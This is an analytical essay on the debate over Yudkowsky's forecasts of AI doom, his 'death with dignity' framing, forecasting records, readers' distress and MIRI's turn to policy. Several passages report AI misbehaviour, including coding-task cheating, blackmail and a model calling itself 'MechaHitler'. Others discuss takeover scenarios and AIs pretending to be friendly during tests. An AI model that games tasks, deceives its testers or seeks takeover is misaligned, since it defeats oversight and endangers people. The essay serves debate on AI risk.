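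Yudkowsky's age at the time is a good reason to discount his nanotechnology forecast, but of his early forecasts, it most resembles his current view. In both cases he expected a new technology to kill everyone soon unless something extraordinary prevented it. Garfinkel made a similar point in reflections he posted after the discussion, adding that few twenty-year-olds found an organisation and give it years of their lives because of such a belief. But he conceded that he had not done enough to support his claim about how much people should defer to Yudkowsky, and that he might drop the example of coherence arguments.

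An alignment researcher objected that anyone who develops new ideas will have a mixed record, and that people with better records have mostly avoided making big claims. The researcher agreed that Yudkowsky was overconfident, but wanted readers to correct for that and still give his outlook a lot of weight. Garfinkel replied that an unusually original thinker doesn't necessarily give especially reliable probabilities, since someone may be first to an idea partly because they were too confident before the evidence arrived.

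This distinction affects how people should donate their money. Another researcher in the thread had heard second-hand that Yudkowsky put the chance of AI killing everyone at 99.99%. If that is right, preventing a pandemic that would kill everyone matters in only one future out of 10,000. At 50% it matters in half of them, so the same project is worth 5,000 times as much. The first researcher thought donors should instead divide their money among several coherent outlooks, which would make the exact probability assigned to each matter much less.

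In a later ACX discussion of extinction forecasts, a commenter compared two kinds of expert. Pilots land planes safely all the time, so passengers should trust them. The television stock-picker Jim Cramer surely knows more about the market than most viewers, but his picks do no better than chance. Yudkowsky has certainly studied AI risk for longer than almost anyone else. That makes his arguments worth reading, but it doesn't show which kind of expert he is.

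Yudkowsky has not asked for deference, as Garfinkel acknowledged. A defender on the EA Forum pointed out that "AGI Ruin" calls for people who could have written the list themselves, unprompted. Some readers did try to assess it themselves. In *On AGI Ruin*, Zvi Mowshowitz warned that he had no technical expertise and would get many things wrong, but many people thought his response would be valuable, and anonymous sponsors paid him to write it. In *Comment on Eliezer Yudkowsky's AGI Ruin*, Ladish thought that very powerful AI might be close, but he referred readers to Yudkowsky's list for the reasons humanity was not ready for it. Ladish noticed the gloom in Yudkowsky's tone and was glad Yudkowsky was open about it.

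### The charge that nothing could prove him wrong

In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares made their case to a wider public in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Two months later, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) compared the book's method to theology in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They began by noting that critics accuse them of destroying the world. They run Mechanize, a company whose goal is to automate all human work, so they have an obvious interest in the answer, but that doesn't refute their argument, just as the convenience of AI safety was not a refutation.

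They complained that the book relies on parables instead of evidence. The chapter on why AI will be misaligned contains a dialogue of about 800 words between two aliens and a longer story about an imaginary AI company, but almost no research on real systems. An online appendix does list real misbehaviour, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheating on coding tasks and Grok calling itself "MechaHitler". Yudkowsky and Soares thought these cases were what one would expect from an AI with alien drives. Barnett and colleagues replied that blackmail, cheating and antisemitism are all typical human behaviour.

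They objected even more strongly to how the book treats good behaviour. Yudkowsky and Soares give a chatbot little credit for being friendly, because its makers trained it to seem friendly. Barnett and colleagues answered that a coworker who brings home-made cookies to the office might be planning to poison everyone, but nobody should believe that without specific evidence.

It can be reasonable to give misbehaviour more weight than friendliness. Suppose an AI with hidden hostile goals would behave well in 95% of tests, because it is pretending, and a safe one in 99%. For a reader who starts at even odds, a good result lowers the probability of hostile goals only from 50% to 49%, while a bad one raises it to 83%. But if bad behaviour is evidence of hostile goals, good behaviour must be at least slight evidence against them. Bad behaviour is also evidence of hostile goals only if a hostile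 AI is more likely to misbehave than a safe one. If a safe AI that had merely picked up human vices would fail just as often, the failures in the appendix should not change anyone's estimate.

Barnett and colleagues also argued that natural selection can adjust only the genome, which contains nothing a person learns during life, whereas training adjusts every connection in a neural network directly. They thought training was more like a child's upbringing. A child raised where everyone condemns lending at interest will very probably condemn it too.

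A commenter on the EA Forum replied that some risks follow from the logic of the situation and may not appear until systems are very capable, and that when researchers demonstrate one early, people dismiss the experiment as a toy. Another commenter thought the dispute over alien drives was a distraction, since a superintelligent human with selfish aims would also be dangerous. This is a strong reply to anyone who finds it reassuring that AI misbehaves in human ways.

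Yudkowsky's theory would be wrong if somebody built a superintelligence with present methods and humanity came through unharmed. But he wants to prevent that experiment, and if he is right, nobody will be left to record the result. The useful test is whether he can predict how weaker systems will behave. Barnett and colleagues said that he and Soares had failed to foresee language models, or how easily companies would make them behave amicably, and had then called the results compatible with their theory.

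ACX readers discussing the book had a related complaint. One had argued that if intelligence brought power, the smartest people would already be running things. Others replied that people had rehashed this objection many times and that Yudkowsky had answered it in an essay 18 years earlier. Another reader disliked how "MIRI types" responded to every point with "Actually we already had this argument and you lost". Readers continued the dispute anyway, using Napoleon and Cortés as examples. Some thought these men showed how far wit and daring could take a person, while others thought they were the lucky ones among thousands of equally able people.

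Another commenter suspected that Yudkowsky was generalising from himself. In this account, he expects any advanced mind to be as coherent as he is because he has an unusually strong sense of integrity and likes to systematise things. This is only a guess about his psychology, but it raises a question researchers can investigate, which is whether advanced AIs would be that coherent. Alexander also thought much depended on how early AIs become coherent.

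### What fast progress confirms

Many early critics thought the subject was science fiction, a view that has held up badly. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd compared about 18 months of AI forecasts with what had happened. He found that the general public and superforecasters, people with outstanding records on geopolitical questions, had underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it.

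| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
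| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | Median AI researcher: about 2054 | September 2026 |

The leaders of AI companies had the clearest financial motive to exaggerate, but they were only slightly too optimistic. Anyone who dismissed them as salesmen would have made worse predictions, which illustrates that a speaker's motive is weak evidence about whether a claim is true.

Forecasters have been right about some things. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compared a survey's median forecasts with results on several benchmarks. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40% and the actual score was 40.7%, although forecasters underestimated the score on a cybersecurity test by 20 percentage points. Todd also found that most people had correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now.

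All of this supports Yudkowsky's claim that AI would not stop at a comfortable level below human ability. It gives less support to his 2008 account of how this would happen, since companies made this progress with vast computing power. Progress can also be fast without being sudden. Todd attributed some of his own misses to not understanding how a steady trend on a logarithmic scale appears in benchmark scores.

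For AI to cause extinction, it has to become powerful enough to kill everyone, its goals have to lead it to do so, and people have to fail to stop it. Suppose a sceptic in 2022 gave these steps probabilities of 10%, 20% and 50%, each conditional on the steps before it. Multiplying them gives a 1% chance of extinction. If progress since then has raised the first probability to 90%, the total becomes 9%, and the sceptic should be far more worried. But even certainty about the first step would raise the total only to 10%. Reaching Yudkowsky's estimate would also require showing that the other two steps are nearly certain. Faster progress may raise their probabilities by leaving less time for alignment research, or lower them by providing better automated researchers to do it.

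A commenter in the April 2022 open thread argued that a capable AI could still lack the knowledge to take over the world. Expertise in car repair doesn't help someone remove an appendix, the commenter wrote, and very little practical knowledge about taking over the world exists anywhere. Much of it is unwritten, so an AI would have to learn by trial and error, and would probably make a fatal mistake while still "small enough to be killed by an angry sysadmin with a crowbar". Someone replied that many dictators succeed on their first or second coup, and that an AI could persuade people online to do anything that requires a body. AI's results in mathematics don't settle this disagreement.

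A good record on ordinary questions may not settle it either. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reported in November that specialised AI systems now equal or beat the best human forecasters on traditional questions, such as who will win an election. He thought the next task was to learn how this success decays on less traditional ones. Human extinction is very far from a traditional question, which limits how much anyone should defer to Yudkowsky or to a superforecaster who thinks extinction unlikely.

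## Whether announcing likely defeat helps or harms

Within days of the April post, readers began arguing, mostly on LessWrong, about whether saying openly that humanity will probably not survive AGI keeps people honest or makes them stop working, which would lower the chance of survival further. People can disagree about this even if they agree that the chance is 1%. Much of the argument concerned the word "dignity".

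### A goal that people can still advance

The case for Yudkowsky's framing starts with people who want humanity to survive but see nothing that gives it a decent chance. They often do nothing, even though some actions are better than others. One LessWrong writer pictured such a person lying in bed depressed, or spending a big tech salary on short-term pleasures, and listed three ways to avoid this. People can change their psychology so that long odds don't stop them, but few manage it. They can convince themselves that some plan will probably work, but beliefs are connected, so one false belief leads to poor predictions and silly decisions elsewhere. Or, as Yudkowsky proposed, they can change their goal from ensuring humanity's survival to adding a little to its log odds, which a person can always try to do.

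Another commenter thought the framing also helps people choose between plans. If two plans both seem to leave the chance of survival at zero, comparing their odds doesn't help, but a person may still sense that one is saner. In the same way, programmers who don't know where the bugs are can still tidy up their code. The commenter conceded that the framing makes no sense for anyone who can't judge dignity more finely than the odds of survival.

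Adopting a new goal can change which action is best. One reader suspected that the log-odds approach breaks the rules of consistent choice behind von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, and it can. Suppose the chance of survival is 0.1%. A safe project would raise it to 0.4%, while a gamble has an even chance of raising it to 1% or leaving it unchanged. The safe project adds two bits of dignity. The gamble adds 3.3 bits half the time, or about 1.7 on average, so someone who maximises average dignity picks the safe project. But the gamble gives humanity a better overall chance of survival, 0.55% rather than 0.4%. Maximising the log odds of that overall chance avoids the conflict, because a higher probability always has higher log odds.

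Yudkowsky also wanted to discourage desperate schemes. He was right to worry about desperate readers, but his framing did not restrain one who asked in the comments about risky strategies that people had previously discarded, since "A cornered rat should always fight." This reader would have broken moral rules for even a tiny improvement in the odds, and suggested letting one researcher control an electrode in the pleasure centre of another's brain. Someone answered that most people misjudge such tiny improvements and often do harm when they think they are helping.

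### Playing to your outs

In *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, Ladish (2022) accepted that people should maximise the log odds of survival but objected to Yudkowsky's name for this attitude, which he found depressing.

Ladish's alternative to "death with dignity" comes from the card game Magic: The Gathering. A player who is far behind will almost always lose by trying to limit the damage. It is better to work out which cards could still win the game, known as "outs", and play as if one of them will turn up, without forgetting that defeat is likely. Ladish disliked the phrase "dying with dignity", and when he searched the web for it, the first results were about terminally ill people ending their own lives. He also disliked being told not to get his hopes up. Hope for a wonderful future helped him get up in the morning, and he didn't think it required him to misjudge the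 odds.

Ladish thought the two attitudes lead to the same strategy, but several commenters doubted that people would act the same way under both. One argued that a Magic player knows what is in the deck, but nobody knows all the ways humanity might survive, so people who play to the outs they can think of may ruin others they have missed. Another imagined a hundred people pursuing their own outs and getting in each other's way. A third said that in a game the worst win is better than the best loss, so any sacrifice is worth making, whereas in life a drastic action might be worth a lot of pain if it improves humanity's chances by 2%, but might not be if it improves them by 0.02%.

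Ladish replied that he worried more about people not trying to make good plans than about people making dangerous ones. A leading alignment researcher had just told him that Yudkowsky's constant talk of failing plans had hurt the researcher's own motivation. This account is second-hand. A new slogan might not have helped, since the researcher was complaining about Yudkowsky's verdicts on plans, not the word "dignity".

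A commenter answered that doing huge damage is much easier than solving alignment. If one reckless plan does as much harm as a hundred good plans do good, a slogan has to inspire more than a hundred good plans for every reckless one to do more good than harm. Ladish thought people drawn to destructive plans tend to carry them out badly, citing the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo. The example is not very reassuring, because the cult killed more than a dozen people with nerve gas on the Tokyo subway.

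Some readers preferred Yudkowsky's phrase. One argued that if survival depends on a lucky surprise at the last moment, the people who have to exploit it should not be panicking for the first time. This reader thought they should therefore get used to the likelihood of death while AGI still seems some way off.

In the most sensible comment, a reader saw a use for both attitudes. This reader had spent a period mourning in 2017 and thought it important, but did not want to be in that mood during daily work. The reader expected many people who had already absorbed Yudkowsky's warnings against self-deception and unethical schemes to do better work by thinking about outs, the remaining ways to succeed.

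### What readers said the posts did to them

One commenter wrote that the April post had "literally brought me to tears", and asked for guidance on living with the idea. The commenter guessed that 10–40% of AI researchers who face it daily suffer badly, but admitted knowing little about them. A climate activist replied that despair had become a major threat to their movement, because some members grew too depressed to act. The movement now treats burnout as a problem it can solve, and asks members what useful work they could sustain for another decade. The activist said people did not need optimism to keep going.

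Three years after reading "AGI Ruin" at 21, someone wrote on LessWrong that they had spent nearly a year burned out and weeping at night. They now work on AI safety, find it deeply rewarding, and consider fear a stage that people pass through. It is hard to say whether the post did them more harm or good.

Other readers were defiant. One said that helping humanity die with dignity felt "tantamount to giving up", and that they would not fight nearly as hard for it as for a future they wanted. But a reader with a well-paid job was more motivated by the thought of dying soon, and wondered whether to look for ways to prevent the catastrophe instead. Another thought it was healthy to no longer have to believe in success, and compared the change to noticing one's feet on the ground.

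One commenter took the phrase literally and proposed working out how to do "civilizational hospice", without saying whether they believed the forecast. Their suggestions included cancelling subscriptions for cryonics, which preserves people at very low temperatures after death in the hope of reviving them. This is close to the resigned meaning that put Ladish off, though Yudkowsky had ruled that meaning out in the post.

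These comments show that the posts distressed some readers and motivated others, but not how often either happened, because unaffected readers had little reason to comment and some of those who felt worst may have stayed away. ACX readers left few such comments between April and June 2022. They argued mostly about whether to believe in the danger and much less about how to live with it.

### Advice for people who expect the worst

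On 13 April 2022 a LessWrong author who writes as Ruby posted *A Quick Guide to Confronting Doom*. Ruby attributed the forum's alarm to both Yudkowsky's post and a run of impressive AI results in the same two weeks, so the post may not have caused all the distress. Ruby was inclined to agree with Yudkowsky, but stressed that there was no consensus and told readers to work out their own expectations. Ruby also advised them to be gentle with themselves, to take weeks or months to absorb the news if they needed to, and to accept that they might not be able to help yet.

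Ruby was also trying to prevent rash political action, and warned of the "unilateralist's curse". When many people could each take the same irreversible step alone, the person who most overestimates its value is the most likely to take it, even if everyone else holds back.

A layperson and longtime LessWrong reader replied that they could not judge for themselves, as advised. The forum's message seemed to be that they would die, and that dying with dignity meant quitting their job and borrowing money for an advanced degree in machine learning. They had no way to check whether this was right. Others answered that grants were available and that many useful jobs didn't require the degree, while one recommended enjoying the sunshine. This advice was kind but didn't help the reader evaluate the argument. Another reader recognised the feeling but distrusted it, suspecting that reading the right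 blogs could make them equally worried about climate change, hyperinflation or animal suffering.

By 2023 there was enough advice to compile in *Mental Health and the Alignment Problem*, which recommends starting with Ruby's guide. Ruby wrote a longer one, *A Slow Guide to Confronting Doom*, in April 2025, after becoming a parent and realising the child was not guaranteed to reach adolescence. Ruby compared the feeling to loving someone with a terminal illness, except that everyone has it. The guide mainly advises readers to let the grief stay, without fighting it or adopting false beliefs to escape it, and to keep enjoying what they can. Ruby argued that someone who loses $999,000 of a million dollars in a fire should not burn the remaining $1,000. Ruby thought there might be a 3% or 5% chance that things would still go well, and wanted to be ready to use it.

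Ruby also noticed that despair can distort a person's estimate. Uncertainty is so uncomfortable that people may raise their P(doom) just to feel certain. Expecting doom can also make people depressed, which makes all their predictions gloomier, including their estimate of doom. Yudkowsky's April post had warned mainly about the opposite error of comforting oneself with unlikely assumptions.

People who expect doom may not live very differently from anyone else. A commenter on *Ozy in Asterisk on coping with AI doom*, a post by the blogger Ozy, found the changes such people had made to their lives "quite mundane". They wondered whether uncertainty made bolder choices too risky, or whether holidays and childcare were the best options available.

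Journalists sometimes ask Yudkowsky how he copes with expecting the world to end, and in late 2025 he gave a longer answer on LessWrong in *Eliezer's Unteachable Methods of Sanity*. He wrote that as an author he considers going mad at the end of the world a cliché, that he does not think the end of the world is about him, and that he has decided to stay sane. He expected almost nobody to be able to copy these methods. The person who asked him to write the post had found it helpful to realise that they could choose not to be melodramatic. Another reader objected that Yudkowsky had explained only what not to do. People whose sense of meaning depends on leaving a mark on the world may not know what a sane response would be if the world is about to end.

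Alexander came closer to describing one in a speech for a winter solstice ceremony, evidently in 2022. *Dying Outside, Part 2*, by Finney, More and Alexander, is about the programmer Hal Finney, who had ALS, a fatal disease that causes gradual paralysis. Finney kept programming with an eye tracker, about fifty times more slowly than before, and wrote that his life was very satisfying. He also arranged for cryonic preservation, although prediction markets put his chance of revival at only 6%.

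Alexander said he hated the "death with dignity" framing and officially thought humanity's chances were pretty good. But he admitted that the phrase cleared the mind, and he found it weird that people had connected the debate with literally dying with dignity. He called despair a failure of rationality, because bad news should change a person's beliefs by exactly the right amount. Someone who learns they will die in a few years still has twenty-four hours tomorrow. This is a good argument that despair does not follow from a high P(doom), though it may not help someone who is already burned out very much.

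### Whether MIRI had given up

Some readers concluded from the April post that MIRI had stopped trying. A defender on LessWrong replied that this was obviously false, since Yudkowsky had defined dignity as improving the odds of survival and was not the only person working there. Another defender said critics had mistaken an organisation that didn't know what to do for one that knew but didn't want to do it.

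The critics had some grounds for their impression. In December 2020 Soares had written that the research MIRI began in 2017 had "largely failed". By 2023 neither he nor Yudkowsky was spending his working days on a technical research programme, and one commenter thought MIRI's published output from 2017 to 2021 looked sparse. But three full-time staff were still pursuing part of the 2017 research, and MIRI was still funding work on the mathematical theory of agents. In a discussion of MIRI's 2025 fundraiser, an employee said that MIRI had decided years earlier to keep its research private by default, for fear of speeding up progress towards superintelligence. Outsiders could easily have mistaken some of this secrecy for inactivity.

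In 2023 MIRI made policy and public communication its priorities. It wanted governments to agree to halt progress towards AI smarter than people, or at least to build an "off switch", the legal and technical ability to shut down a dangerous project. MIRI's leaders had lost more hope for a technical solution, but policymakers and the public had responded to warnings of extinction better than the leaders expected. An article by Yudkowsky was the most visited page on *TIME* magazine's website for a week, and Senator Chuck Schumer opened a forum on AI by asking the participants for their P(doom). MIRI still thought its policy work was very unlikely to save humanity, but considered the situation "a little less bleak" than a year before.

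MIRI's experience suggests that a very pessimistic message can make people act. It is hard to know how much the message contributed, because ChatGPT and GPT-4 had recently appeared and the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio had begun issuing their own public warnings. Lisa Thiergart, who worked at MIRI, disagreed with the new priorities. She thought MIRI was better at research, and that technical evidence for government advisers and AI companies would achieve more than philosophical arguments for the public.

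A LessWrong commenter worried that a general mood of hopelessness would discourage other scientists from trying to solve alignment. By their estimate, only ten to twenty people had ever attacked the problem with original ideas, which was too few to show that it was hopeless. The commenter noted that physicists had spent decades looking for the ether, a substance they thought carried light, before Einstein showed that they didn't need it. Another commenter feared that MIRI would lose its credibility if alignment research seemed to make progress in the next few years, even if the progress was illusory. Someone replied that MIRI should say what it believes, and that people should trust it less if it turns out to be wrong.
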